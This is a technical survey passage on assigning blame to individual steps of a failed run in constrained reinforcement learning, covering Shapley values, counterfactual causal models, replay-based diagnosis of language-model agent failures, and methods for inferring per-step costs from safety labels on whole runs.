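A witness proves something about a whole policy, but a designer often has to explain one bad run. A run that costs 1 at each of 26 steps exceeds a per-run limit of 25, even if the policy's expected cost is within budget. Several reasonable methods for deciding which steps are to blame give different answers.

### Three rules for blaming steps

The simplest rule is to blame the step at which the running total crosses the limit, which here is the 26th. Under the but-for test, a step is to blame if the run would have stayed within the limit without it. Removing any one step leaves a total of 25, so all 26 steps are to blame. If the run had 27 costly steps, a worse violation, removing one would still leave 26, so no step would be to blame.

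The Shapley value avoids this by averaging. Imagine adding the costs one at a time in a random order and blaming the step that takes the total over the limit. With 27 equal costs, that is always the 26th one added. Each step is equally likely to be in that position, so each gets 1/27 of the blame. In general, the share of step i in a run of n costly steps is

φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

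The sum covers every set S of other steps, and v(S) is 1 if the costs of the steps in S alone add up to more than the limit and 0 otherwise. The factorials give the fraction of orders in which exactly the steps in S come before step i.

The last column of this table adds a run with costs of 2, 1 and 1, in that order, and a limit of 2.

| Rule | Question it answers | 26 steps, limit 25 | 27 steps, limit 25 | Costs 2, 1, 1, limit 2 |
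|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing | When did the run go over its limit? | the 26th | the 26th | the second |
| But-for | Would removing this step alone have kept the run within its limit? | all 26 | none | the first |
| Shapley | What share of the violation belongs to this step? | 1/26 each | 1/27 each | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 |

In the run with unequal costs, the first step has half the cost but two-thirds of the blame, because it takes the total over the limit in four of the six possible orders.

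The crossing step shows when an alarm should have sounded, and some of the learned per-step scores in the next section also peak there. The but-for test is useful for finding a single change that would have prevented the violation. The Shapley value gives shares that add up to 1, but it ignores the order of events. In the run with 27 costly steps, it gives the last step as much blame as the first, even though the run had already exceeded the limit by then.

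*Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) defines the but-for test for sets of actions as well as single actions. Any two of the 27 steps together are then a but-for cause, because removing both leaves 25. There are 351 such pairs, so the designer learns that two steps had to change but not which two.

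So far, each rule has deleted a step's cost and left the rest of the run as it was. A real agent can only take a different action, which may lead to other states and decisions later. Triantafyllou and colleagues discuss an example in which a bodyguard puts an antidote in a victim's coffee, and an assassin who sees this then adds poison. The assassin would not have added the poison without the antidote. But if the poison is held fixed, the antidote seems to have saved the victim's life, and a well-known extension of the but-for test by Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl gives that answer. In simulated card games, correcting for such problems changed the players' degrees of responsibility by as much as 50% to 112% in total, depending on the method.

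### Why transition probabilities can't answer "what if?"

Suppose a robot can pass a parked van on the left or the right, and it collides half the time on either side. The robot goes left and collides. Whether it would also have collided on the right depends on what causes the randomness.

| What decides the outcome | Chance of a collision on the right, given one on the left |
|---|---|
| A pedestrian blocks both sides or neither | 100% |
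| Separate pedestrians block each side independently | 50% |
| One pedestrian always blocks exactly one side | 0% |

The transition probabilities are the same in all three cases. Collecting more runs would not help, because each run shows what happened on only one side.

A structural causal model supplies the missing information. It writes the next state as a fixed function of the state, the action and a random term U_t, which stands for the run's luck at that step:

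s_{t+1} = g(s_t, a_t, U_t)

To find out what another action would have done, the designer first works out which values of U_t are consistent with what happened. She then changes the action and recalculates the next state with those same values:

P_τ(s′|s,a) = E[ 1{g(s,a,U_t) = s′} | s_t, a_t, s_{t+1} ]

Here τ is the observed run, and 1{…} equals 1 if the condition inside holds and 0 otherwise. This transition probability averages only over random draws consistent with the run, whereas an ordinary one averages over all possible draws.

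Some function g can always reproduce an MDP's transition probabilities, but usually many can, and they may disagree about the alternatives. Tsirtsis, De and Gomez Rodriguez (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, settle the matter by assuming a particular form, the Gumbel-max model:

s_{t+1} = argmax_s [ log P(s|s_t,a_t) + U_{t,s} ]

Each possible next state s gets an independent random number U_{t,s} from the standard Gumbel distribution, which is added to the logarithm of that state's transition probability. The state with the highest sum occurs, and this reproduces the transition probabilities exactly. Changing the action changes the logarithms but leaves the random numbers the same.

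The Gumbel-max model has a property called counterfactual stability. If the new action multiplies the probability of the observed next state by at least as much as the probability of another state, the outcome would not have switched to that other state. The collision probability is the same on both sides of the van, so the model implies that the robot would certainly have collided on the right as well.

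If the right side led to a collision only 20% of the time, the answer would be 40%. With only two outcomes, the Gumbel-max model is equivalent to drawing a random number between 0 and 1, with a collision whenever the number is below the collision probability of the chosen side. A collision on the left means that the number was below 0.5, and the chance that it was also below 0.2 is 0.2/0.5. Other causal models with the same transition probabilities give answers anywhere from 0% to 40%. In this example, the Gumbel-max model therefore gives the highest possible chance that the alternative would also have led to a collision, which puts the least blame on the robot's choice. This result depends on the model's causal assumption, which no record of the robot's runs could confirm.

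### Searching for a run that would have gone better

With a causal model, a designer can look for the best alternative that changes at most k of the run's actions. Tsirtsis and colleagues do this by working backwards from the end. Let h(s,r,c) be the highest expected reward over the last r steps, starting in state s with at most c changes left, and let a_obs be the action that the real run took at that step. Then

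h(s,r,c) = max{ keep(s,r,c), change(s,r,c) }

keep(s,r,c) = R(s,a_obs) + Σ_{s′} P_τ(s′|s,a_obs) h(s′, r − 1, c)

change(s,r,c) = max_{a ≠ a_obs} [ R(s,a) + Σ_{s′} P_τ(s′|s,a) h(s′, r − 1, c − 1) ]

where R(s,a) is the reward for the step. When no changes are left, only the "keep" option remains. The observed run narrows down its luck without fixing it completely, so the result is a plan that responds to how the alternative run unfolds. The computing time grows with the square of the number of states, which limits the method to small models.

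To apply this to a CMDP, a designer could use the negative of the cost as the reward. To check whether the run would have stayed within a limit of 25, she also has to include the running total of the cost in the state, as with the anytime constraints in the first section. For the run with 27 costly steps, no single change would be enough, but two would be if each step had a cost-free alternative.

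Tsirtsis and colleagues tested the search on records of 73 patients treated for depression with cognitive behavioural therapy. Each patient had 10 to 20 weekly sessions, and the therapist chose a theme for each from a fixed list. The model had five levels of depression severity. Changing up to three themes would have improved the outcome only modestly for most patients. For one patient in five, the average outcome would have improved by more than 3%.

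For one patient the gain was 9.5%. The search mostly changed three sessions, the earliest when the patient's symptoms had begun to worsen again. It replaced work on thought patterns with behavioural activation, another listed theme. A clinical psychology researcher who had worked on the original trial considered this sensible, because work on thought patterns is very difficult when symptoms are severe. Her opinion makes the explanation plausible, but nobody can check whether this patient would have recovered faster. Tsirtsis and colleagues acknowledge that how useful the explanations are depends crucially on the causal model they chose.

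In a simulator, a designer can record the random events in a run and replay them. *ACTER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2024) uses this to search for sequences of actions that would have avoided a failure such as a car crash. The search covers only the last few actions before the failure, five in the driving task. An evolutionary algorithm makes random changes to the original actions, combines promising sequences, and discards any that still end in failure when the traffic behaves as it did before. It scores the rest on how few, small and recent their changes are, and on how often they still avoid failure when the traffic behaves differently. These criteria conflict, so ACTER returns several alternatives, such as slowing down or changing lanes.

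The driving agent crashed in 247 of 1,000 test runs, and ACTER found a way to avoid the crash in 89% of those crashes. The best of five simpler methods managed 53%, though those methods could change only one action. ACTER's alternative actions also avoided a crash in 85% of simulations with different traffic, compared with 61% to 76% for the simpler methods. In a second task, keeping a tomato plant alive, ACTER found an alternative for all 62 of the agent's failures. The reported chance that an alternative would work in different weather is zero, so one that correctly explains a failure in one run can be useless for preventing a failure in the next.

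The user study had discouraging results. Gajcin and Dusparic showed 60 people examples of crashes with explanations, then asked them to diagnose new crashes without help. Half had seen ACTER's full explanations, and the other half had seen only which action to change, without the alternative.

| | Full explanation | Only the action to change |
|---|---|---|
| Found an action that could have prevented the crash | 42.59% | 42.22% |
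| Found a way to prevent it | 17.03% | 18.5% |

The full explanations made no significant difference to either result, but participants who saw them rated them as more useful and reported more confidence in their understanding of the agent. Alternatives did help people in the robot-planning study described earlier, but those participants judged a plan while looking at its alternatives. ACTER's users had to apply what they had learned to new crashes. They were also not experts, and a developer might learn more from the same explanations.

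### Effects through later actions and later states

A different action can affect the outcome by changing the situation directly and by leading to different decisions later. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) separates these two effects. In its main example, an AI system recommends treatments for a simulated hospital patient with sepsis, and a clinician can override them. In one run where the treatment failed, it would have had an 82% chance of success if the clinician had overridden the AI at step 10. About 46% of this effect comes from what the AI and the clinician would have done afterwards, and about 54% from the change in the patient's condition.

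Write Y for the outcome. The calculation uses three values:

- Y_old, the outcome of the real run
- Y_new, the expected outcome with the new action
- Y_mix, the expected outcome with the old action, but with every later action as it would have been after the new one

The part due to later actions is Y_mix − Y_old, and the part due to later states is Y_new − Y_mix. They add up to the total effect, Y_new − Y_old, because Y_mix cancels.

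Suppose the robot's policy is to pick up a load and then drive fast if the load is heavy and slowly if it is light. In one run it took the heavy load and incurred a cost of 1. With the light load the cost would have been 0, so the total effect of switching to the light load is −1. The cost would also have been 0 if the robot had kept the heavy load but driven slowly, as it would have with the light one. The formula therefore attributes the whole effect to the later choice of speed and none to the load.

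A more obvious way to measure the load's own effect is to change the load and keep the speed as it was, but this counts the saving twice, as adding up the careless policy's advantages did earlier. Triantafyllou and colleagues found a similar mismatch in one of their experiments. Their formula avoids it by changing the later actions first and the state second. The opposite order also gives parts that add up, but it attributes everything to the load, as the choice of baseline did when comparing two policies.

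The method can also split the part due to later actions among the agents, using the Shapley value. It can assign the part due to later states mainly to the moments whose randomness matters most, measured by how much knowing that randomness would reduce uncertainty about the effect.

In one experiment, a language model acted as a planner and told two simulated robots which objects to fetch. When Triantafyllou and colleagues forced one robot to pick up a different object, part of the effect came from later actions, but only that robot's own. When they changed the planner's instruction instead, the total effect was the same, but all of it came from how the agents responded, because the planner can't move anything itself.

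They also simulated 600 sepsis runs in which treatment failed, and examined 8,728 alternative actions that would each have raised the chance of success by at least 80 percentage points. When they measured the effects through the AI and through the clinician separately, the sum differed from the joint effect by up to 95%, whereas the Shapley shares always added up to the joint effect. The clinician's share fell as the simulated clinician trusted the AI more, and reached zero when the clinician never overrode the AI.

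These results depend on another assumption about luck. Triantafyllou and colleagues rank the possible outcomes and assume that a higher value of the random term never leads to a lower-ranked outcome. They could not know the right ranking for the sepsis simulator, so they repeated the analysis with five other rankings chosen at random and reached similar conclusions. That supports the average shares, but the explanation of any single run could still change with the ranking.

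They suggest using the decomposition to assign blame. In the example above, the clinician might reasonably be expected to know how a treatment affects the patient but not how an unfamiliar AI would respond. The clinician would then bear 73.5%, rather than all, of the blame for not overriding the AI.

### Responsibility of states

The Shapley value can also divide responsibility among states instead of steps. Mascle, Baier and colleagues (2021), in *Responsibility and verification*, imagine an opponent who takes control of the choices in a system's states, one state at a time in random order. A state's importance is the probability that the opponent's takeover of that state is what first makes the system unable to meet its requirement.

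In their example, a program keeps testing a server. It fails if the server keeps giving wrong answers or if the program stops testing. The server's state and the state in which the program waits between tests each have an importance of 1/2. When the program gains a backup server and can choose which server to test, the system works if its designer controls the waiting state and at least two of the other three: the two servers and the state that chooses between them. The waiting state keeps its importance of 1/2, and the other three have 1/6 each. An older measure, based only on the smallest set of states that matters, would give all four states 1/3 and so would not show that the waiting state is more important than the others.

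Importance describes a system rather than a particular run. *Backward Responsibility in Transition Systems Beyond Safety* (Baier, Klatt and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to a single failed run.

1. Choose a set of states C that may act differently from how they did in the run.
2. In every other state of the run, remove all transitions except the one that the run took.
3. Give C a value of 1 if its states can now prevent the failure and 0 if they can't.
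4. Use the Shapley value to divide responsibility among the states.

Suppose the delivery robot went from Start to Corridor and incurred the cost. Freeing Start prevents the cost, since the robot can take the road, while freeing Corridor doesn't help. Start therefore has all the responsibility and Corridor has none. In the load example, freeing the choice of either load or speed is enough, so each gets half. Unlike in the decomposition above, the answer doesn't depend on a choice of order.

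The method still needs an assumption about states that the run never visited. The optimistic version assumes that they would help avoid the failure, and the pessimistic version assumes that they would help cause it. Suppose the road has a junction from which the robot could turn back into the corridor. Start still has all the responsibility in the optimistic version, but the pessimistic version splits it equally between Start and the junction, even though the run never reached the junction.

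The optimistic version can assign no responsibility to late steps, even costly ones. This happens in the earlier run with 27 costly steps if the state includes the running total and a cost-free action is available at every step. Changing any one of the first 26 steps takes the run into states it never visited, where the method assumes that everything goes well, so each of those steps gets 1/26 of the responsibility. The 27th gets none because the run was already over its limit. The earlier Shapley calculation gave every step 1/27 because it held all the other costs fixed.

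The optimistic shares are efficient to compute for safety requirements. In the pessimistic version, even deciding whether a state has any responsibility is NP-complete. Both versions consider only whether a transition is possible, not how probable it is, so a one-in-a-million escape route counts as much as a reliable one.

*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) accounts for chance but divides responsibility among agents. In its example, two self-driving vehicles approach an icy junction and neither brakes, so they are certain to crash. If they had braked, the first would have failed to stop 20% of the time and the second 60%.

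| Vehicles that keep to not braking | Lowest possible chance of a crash |
|---|---|
| both | 1 |
| only the first | 0.6 |
| only the second | 0.2 |
| neither | 0.12 |

The Shapley value gives the first vehicle a responsibility of 0.64 and the second 0.24, because braking would have been more effective for the first. The shares add up to 0.88 instead of 1 because the chance of a crash would have been 0.12 even if both had braked. These figures are based on the vehicles' strategies before anyone knows how the ice will affect them, so they don't show whether braking would have prevented a particular crash.

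### Testing blame by replay

AI agents built on language models carry out long tasks by calling software tools. Researchers have begun to check explanations of these agents' mistakes by changing the blamed step and running the agent again. The agents in these studies fail by doing a task incorrectly, not by violating a CMDP constraint, and they have no cost function or budget. The studies are still useful here because they test whether the blamed step affected the outcome.

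Most earlier tests compared the blamed step with a human or machine label. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) puts the best accuracy of language models that only read the record at about 14% on Who&When, a common benchmark of this kind. *FALAT* (Rafi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) does better by separating steps that introduce an error from steps that only pass it on. It first works out how the task should have gone, without looking at the agent's intermediate steps. It then traces which suspicious steps could have affected the final answer, and considers whether correcting each of the leading candidates would have fixed that answer. It found the labelled step in 46.0% of automatically generated runs and 29.1% of hand-crafted ones, compared with 37.3% and 17.0% for an earlier specialised method.

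However, agreement with a label can be misleading. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) cites Naagarajan and Streif's finding that always naming the last step is correct 67% to 96% of the time on existing test suites. The same rule did little better than chance on failures where replay could confirm the decisive step. An accuracy figure therefore means little without this rule's score for comparison.

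Shah's method keeps the run unchanged up to a chosen step, then repeatedly lets the agent choose again at that step and continue to the end. The step's effect is the resulting change in the probability of a bad outcome. For a delivery that went short, choosing again at Start would measure the cost advantage of going short. Unlike the causal models above, this replay samples new random outcomes after the chosen step, so it shows what would usually happen from that point, not what would have happened in that particular run.

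Choosing an early step again also means choosing all the later steps again, so an irrelevant early step can appear to matter. Shah therefore blames the latest step at which a new choice still makes a clear difference. If a customer's message tricks an agent into giving a refund, this rule points to the step where the agent decided on the refund, not the later one where it called the refund tool.

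When two mistakes cause a failure only together, Shah uses the Shapley value to divide the blame between them. In a test on an artificial model with two such steps, their shares were 0.44 and 0.45, close to the correct total of 0.91 when added together. A third, irrelevant step got a share of about zero. Shah checked the method's accuracy only on artificial models of this kind, so its accuracy on real agents is unknown.

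Canale and Soulis tested diagnoses of 62 failures by real agents in a simulated office for an online shop. The agents had to issue refunds, handle product recalls and correct stock records, and the runs averaged 66 steps. A language model read each failed run, named one step and proposed a different action for it. The researchers restored the simulation to the moment before that step, substituted the proposed action and let the original agent continue from there five times. They did the same with the agent's original action as a control, and scored the diagnosis by the difference in success rates.

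The control matters because agents sometimes recover by themselves. When restarted at a random step with the original action, they succeeded 27.7% of the time. After subtracting this recovery, the 13 models scored between 32.3 and 51.3 percentage points, with Grok 4.7 at the top. None of the differences between models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. There were five failures that no model ever repaired. Always choosing the last step does well against labels, but much worse when the repair has to work. When Canale and Soulis made GPT-6.1 Sol follow this rule, its score fell from 45.2 to 28.1.

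A successful repair doesn't prove that the chosen step was the original mistake. In one run, the agent sent a customer an incomplete email. Nine models proposed a better email at step 43, and the agent then succeeded in four or five of its five attempts. Two other models had the agent look up an order at step 34, and it then succeeded in three of five attempts. Both changes helped, so no single step can correctly be labeled the cause. Canale and Soulis acknowledge that their score measures whether an intervention works, and that a working intervention may not identify the earliest cause of the failure.

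Replay also requires an environment that a researcher can restore. The simulated office is deterministic, and the software checks that the replay reproduces every recorded observation before it changes anything. Shah excludes tools with real side effects. If a robot had hit someone, a designer would have to replay the run in a simulator, and the verdict would depend on how well the simulator reproduced the conditions of the accident.

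## Inferring per-step costs from labels on whole runs

Most of the methods so far start from a cost function, but often nobody has written one. Someone watching a self-driving car can recognise a reckless drive without a formula for aggressive lane changes or risky overtaking. The designer may then have only a label marking each run as safe, unsafe or stopped by a supervisor. Three recent methods turn such labels into a cost or score for each step, which an ordinary CMDP algorithm can then use. Another option is to learn from an expert's behaviour, but *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) explains that several objectives can fit the same behaviour.

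The inferred costs can help train a safer policy, but they are weaker evidence about where a violation came from, because many different sets of per-step costs fit the same labels.

### Giving every step the label of its segment

*Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) presents RLSF (reinforcement learning from safety feedback). An evaluator, either a person or a program, watches a run and then labels consecutive segments of it, which can be as short as one step or as long as the whole run. A segment is unsafe if it contains at least one unsafe step. The method assumes that the designer knows the budget and that each step costs either 0 or 1.

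A neural network estimates p(s,a), the probability that taking action a in state s is safe. A segment is safe only if all its steps are safe, so

P(segment is safe) = Π_t p(s_t,a_t)

where Π_t means the product over the steps. Training on this formula directly is difficult when segments are long. If the network gives each of 1,000 steps a 99% chance of being safe, the product is only about 0.00004, and training becomes unstable. For unsafe segments, RLSF therefore replaces 1 − Π_t p(s_t,a_t), the probability that at least one step is unsafe, with Π_t (1 − p(s_t,a_t)), the probability that all of them are. The effect is to give every step the label of its segment. The best estimate is then

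p*(s,a) = n_safe(s,a) / (n_safe(s,a) + n_unsafe(s,a))

where n_safe and n_unsafe are how often the state and action appear in safe and unsafe segments. RLSF assigns a cost of 1 when p* is below 1/2, and 0 otherwise.

In the robot example, suppose the evaluator labels a whole delivery unsafe if it passes through the corridor. Taking the short route and being in Corridor both occur only in unsafe deliveries, so each gets a cost of 1. A delivery by the short route then has an inferred cost of 2, twice the true cost.

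The inferred costs also depend on which runs the evaluator sees. Suppose every delivery first passes through a harmless loading dock. If 30% of the labelled runs are unsafe, p* for the dock is 0.7 and its inferred cost is 0. If 60% are unsafe, p* is 0.4 and the inferred cost is 1, even though the dock is still harmless.

Chirra and colleagues prove that RLSF errs only by overestimating cost, provided that the labelled runs cover every state and action. It may assign a cost to safe steps but never misses unsafe ones, so a policy that stays within budget on the inferred cost also does so on the true cost. They also show that the overestimate is guaranteed to be zero only if each segment is a single step. As with the pessimistic cost critics in an earlier section, an error that helps keep the agent safe can still mislead someone looking for the source of the cost.

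The RLSF experiments covered 11 benchmark tasks and three driving scenarios. A program generated the labels from the true costs. Only seven of the benchmark tasks used labels on whole runs. The other four used a label for every step because they had small obstacles that the agent touched only briefly. The driving scenarios also used per-step labels, because the untrained policy was so unsafe that every long segment would have been unsafe. The hardest tasks therefore didn't test whether RLSF can find the unsafe steps within a run.

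With whole-run labels, the results varied by task. A simulated walker earned 94% as much reward as the best run of PPO-Lagrangian, a standard algorithm that was given the true costs, and violated its constraint on 0.05% of steps. A simulated car earned 65% as much as the best PPO-Lagrangian run and violated its constraint on 0.54% of steps. The car performed better when Chirra and colleagues raised its budget to compensate for the overestimated costs, but they had no way to calculate the right increase in advance.

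### Scoring each step by the fall in the probability of safety

RLSF must be given the budget, whereas *TRACES* (Low and Kumar, 2025) infers costs without being given it. Its labels indicate only whether the total cost of a run, or of part of a run, is within the budget.

They first tried to learn a cost function ĉ and a budget b̂ together, with the probability of safety depending on b̂ − Σ_t ĉ(s_t,a_t). They point out that many combinations fit the labels. For example, adding the same constant to the budget and to the total cost leaves the difference unchanged. Their main method, TraCeS, learns a safety score for each step instead. Write P_t for the estimated probability that the run is safe up to and including step t, with a value of 1 before the run begins. The score for step t is

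g_t = P_t / P_{t−1}

When the scores are multiplied, the intermediate probabilities cancel, so the product is the estimated probability that the whole run is safe:

P_T = g_0 × g_1 × … × g_T

TraCeS requires every score to be between 0 and 1, so a run can never become safer as it continues. This makes sense if costs are never negative. A neural network computes the scores using a summary it keeps of the run so far, because the effect of a step depends on how much of the budget earlier steps have used.

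A CMDP algorithm needs costs that can be summed over steps, so TraCeS uses −log g_t as the cost of step t. The aim that at least 90% of runs be safe becomes a limit of −log 0.9, or about 0.105, on the expected total cost. This limit is stricter than the original aim. Suppose 99% of a policy's runs are certainly safe and the other 1% have an estimated safety of 0.00001. Without discounting, the expected total cost is about 0.115, so the policy breaks the limit even though it meets the original aim.

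Low and Kumar tested TraCeS on 12 simulated control tasks. The true cost of each step was 0 or 1, and the true budget was 25. The trained policies stayed within the budget on average on all 12 tasks. On the eight tasks in their main table, the average costs ranged from 11.3 to 24.1, and training used about 2,700 to 5,800 labelled runs per task. The version that learned a cost function and a budget exceeded the true budget on several tasks, with an average cost of 284 on one of them.

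The same experiments included RLSF, which was given the budget. On one task its average cost was 1.6 out of an allowed 25, whereas PPO-Lagrangian, which was given the true costs, averaged 21.5. This gap would be expected if RLSF overestimates costs. But on another task RLSF's average cost was 33.8, so the theoretical guarantee did not hold in practice.

Low and Kumar knew the true costs, so they could also check where TraCeS placed the inferred cost. It assigned little to long stretches with no true cost, and the inferred cost spiked just after many of the costly steps. The largest peak usually came when the running total reached 25. On average, the inferred cost was highest in the five steps after that point.

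This peak comes from the labels. If every costly step has a cost of 1, a perfect classifier would label the run safe through the 25th costly step and unsafe from the 26th. Every score before the 26th would be 1, so TraCeS would assign all of the inferred cost to the step that crosses the limit, as the rule in the previous section does. Low and Kumar argue that a low score means a high cost, but here the 26th costly step has the same cost as each of the 25 before it, so a more accurate classifier would make the per-step scores less like the true costs.

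### Charging each step for a change in the prediction

*Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL* (Gelo, Nangue Tasse et al., 2026) describes an algorithm, RCI, that instead uses a prediction about the end of the run. RCI learns from a fixed set of recorded runs and can't obtain more labels. A supervisor or automatic monitor stops a run at its first unsafe step. The total cost C is 1 for a stopped run and 0 otherwise.

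A neural network reads each run from the beginning and predicts its total cost. If Ĉ_t is the prediction after step t, the new cost of that step is

c̃_t = Ĉ_t − Ĉ_{t−1}

where Ĉ_{−1}, the value before the first step, is 0. The last step also gets a correction of C − Ĉ_T, so that the costs add up to the true total even when the prediction is wrong.

Suppose the predictions after four steps are 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.9, and a supervisor then stops the run. The new costs are 0.1, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.3. The last cost includes a correction of 0.1. The third step gets the largest cost because the prediction rose most there. If the run had ended safely after the same predictions, the last step would have a cost of −0.7 and the total would be zero.

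With a perfect predictor, each cost from the second step on is exactly the amount by which that step increased the probability of a violation. Gelo and colleagues say this holds for every step, but the first step's cost also includes the risk that existed before the agent acted, because the predictions start from zero. For example, going short raises the robot's risk from 0.3 to 1, an increase of 0.7, but RCI assigns it a cost of 1.

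Later costs can also reflect luck as well as the agent's choices. Suppose the robot passes the parked van from the previous section on the left, and the chance of a collision is 50% on either side. After the robot chooses, the prediction is 0.5. If the robot then collides, the prediction rises to 1, and RCI assigns the extra 0.5 to the step at which the collision appears in the data, although no choice at that step made the collision more likely.

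A real predictor may not spread the cost over the run at all. The paper's training objective scores only the prediction for the complete run, so a network could ignore the early steps and base its prediction on the violation itself. *RUDDER* (2018), which introduced the redistribution method that RCI uses, describes a similar "explaining away problem", in which the network predicts the outcome from later states and misses the earlier actions that led to it.

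Gelo and colleagues tested RCI on highway driving and on a robotic arm that had to avoid a hazard, with 5,000 recorded runs for each task. They report that RCI cut violation rates roughly fivefold and led to fewer violations than training on the stop labels alone or on the output of a classifier. RCI was also more robust than those two methods to shifting the stop labels by up to 15 steps and to reversing the labels of 20% of the runs. They found no statistically significant loss of reward, but with five training seeds, they could easily have missed a moderate loss.

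### Prediction is not the same as causation

Gelo and colleagues also show maps of the cost critics' estimates for highway driving. The critic trained on stop labels gives a high cost only where runs ended, while RCI's estimates rise gradually as the car approaches traffic. In their view, this confirms that the method "recovers meaningful temporal causality". But in their conclusion, they say RCI captures "statistical, not causal, associations" and identifies risky situations instead of actions that cause harm.

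The second description is the accurate one. Suppose a driver brakes hard on seeing a pedestrian, but the recorded data don't include pedestrians. Hard braking will then often come before a collision, so the prediction will rise when the driver brakes. RCI will assign the cost to braking, even though braking made the collision less likely.

The maps don't support the causal claim either. An accurate cost-to-go rises on the way to a collision even when the whole cost comes at the end, just as the robot's Q_C for going short is 1 although the immediate cost is 0. The difference between the maps is therefore evidence that RCI's critic learned more from the available data, which is an advantage for training a policy.

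### Why run totals cannot single out the costly step

Gelo and colleagues prove that redistributing the cost does not change the problem that the algorithm has to solve. Their condition is that the new costs have the same total as the original ones in every run:

Σ_t c̃_t = C(τ) for every run τ

If the totals match in every run, their averages also match under every policy. The same policies are then within budget, and the Lagrangian J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d) is unchanged for each policy π and multiplier λ. The best policy is therefore also the same.

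The correction at the last step guarantees equal totals, however bad the predictions are. Gelo and colleagues present this as a strength, and it is one for finding a policy. But the theorem would also hold if the network's predictions were random numbers, if the designer assigned the whole cost to the first step, or if the designer divided it equally among all the steps, as in a method that *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition* (2021) calls uniform reward redistribution. The theorem therefore can't show that any particular step's share of the cost is correct.

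To see how the methods differ in the robot example, suppose the designer has labels for all deliveries and TraCeS also gets labels for parts of deliveries. The table shows how each method would divide the inferred cost of a short delivery if its estimates were perfect.

| Method | Going short at Start | Corridor |
|---|---|---|
| RLSF, with labels on whole runs | 50% | 50% |
| TraCeS | 0% | 100% |
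| RCI | 100% | 0% |

TraCeS estimates whether the run has already become unsafe, which happens in Corridor, while RCI predicts whether it will become unsafe, which the robot determines at Start. Both sets of numbers can be useful, but neither shows where the cost "really" arose, because each method adds its own way of assigning the cost to a step.

### Where the theorem stops holding

Gelo and colleagues define the expected cost of a CMDP with discounting, but their condition for equal totals has no discount factor. The theorem does not hold with discounting, because moving a cost to an earlier step increases its discounted value. With a discount factor of 0.9, the robot's original expected cost is 0.9p, where p is the probability of going short, so a budget of 0.3 allows p up to 1/3. If the cost moves from Corridor to Start, the expected cost is p, and the limit on p falls to 0.3. A policy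 with p = 0.32 is feasible under the original costs but not after the move. The effect grows with the number of steps the cost moves. With a discount factor of 0.99, a cost of 1 has a discounted value of 1 at the first step but 0.37 at step 100.

The theorem holds again if the discounted totals match:

Σ_t γ^t c̃_t = Σ_t γ^t c_t for every run

RCI could meet this condition by predicting the discounted total and dividing each change in the prediction by γ^t. If the CMDP has no discounting, RCI meets the condition without changes.

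Redistribution also preserves constraints that depend only on each run's total cost, such as a limit on the probability that a run goes over budget. It does not preserve constraints that apply at every moment. Until the run ends, the running total of RCI's costs equals the latest prediction, because the earlier predictions cancel. Suppose the running total may never exceed 0.3. A car drifts towards a truck, the predicted risk rises to 0.8, and the car then moves away and finishes safely. The running total stays at zero under the original costs but reaches 0.8 under RCI's costs, because the limit on harm has become a limit on predicted risk. The run therefore breaks the limit even though no harm occurred.

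*AutoCost* (He, Zhao and Liu, 2023) notes that strictly meeting a limit of zero on expected cost is equivalent to being safe in every state. This is true when costs can't be negative. Redistributed costs can be negative, so a total of zero can include a step that costs 0.8 and a later one that costs −0.8.

### Moving cost with a potential

There is a simple formula for moving costs that works with discounting. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) introduced it for rewards in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. Choose any function Φ that gives a number, called a potential, to each state, with Φ = 0 when the run has ended. For a step from s to s′, the new cost is

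c′(s,a,s′) = c(s,a) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent pays the potential of the state it enters and gets back the potential of the state it leaves. Over a whole run, the added terms are

Σ_t γ^t [γΦ(s_{t+1}) − Φ(s_t)] = −Φ(s_0)

because the payment for entering each state cancels the refund for leaving it. Only the potential of the starting state remains, and the policy has no influence on where a run starts. If Φ is zero in every starting state, the discounted total of each run is unchanged. If it isn't, every policy's expected cost changes by the same amount, and the designer has to change the budget to match.

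If there is no discounting in the robot example and the potential is k in Corridor and zero everywhere else, then going short costs 0 + k − 0 = k. The step in Corridor costs 1 + 0 − k = 1 − k.

| k | Going short | Corridor | Total for a short delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | −2 | 1 |

The total is 1 for any k, and long deliveries still cost nothing, so no number of labels on whole deliveries can determine k. If the designer split the expected cost by visits, as in an earlier section, Start's share would be 0.3k and Corridor's would be 0.3(1 − k). Those shares are meaningful if she defined the cost herself, because she chose k = 0. If an algorithm inferred the costs from run totals, the shares depend on how it picked k.

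In every such problem, different per-step costs can fit the same labels on whole runs. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves that even the exact discounted total of every possible run determines the per-step rewards only up to potential shaping, with a potential of zero in the starting states. The rewards of steps that no run can reach also remain unknown. The same holds for costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed. A label that shows only whether the total is above a budget contains less information than the total, so it leaves at least as much undetermined.

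*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also proves that any change to the rewards other than potential shaping and rescaling can lead to a worse policy unless one assumes more about the problem. He et al. tried one such change by adding a cost for each decrease in an agent's distance from the nearest hazard. This would have been potential shaping if moving away had reduced the total cost by a matching amount. Because it didn't, an agent that repeatedly approaches and retreats keeps accumulating cost even if it never touches anything. With this extra cost, CPO quickly stopped violating the constraint but received much less reward, while PPO-Lagrangian came close to zero violations and kept a satisfactory reward.

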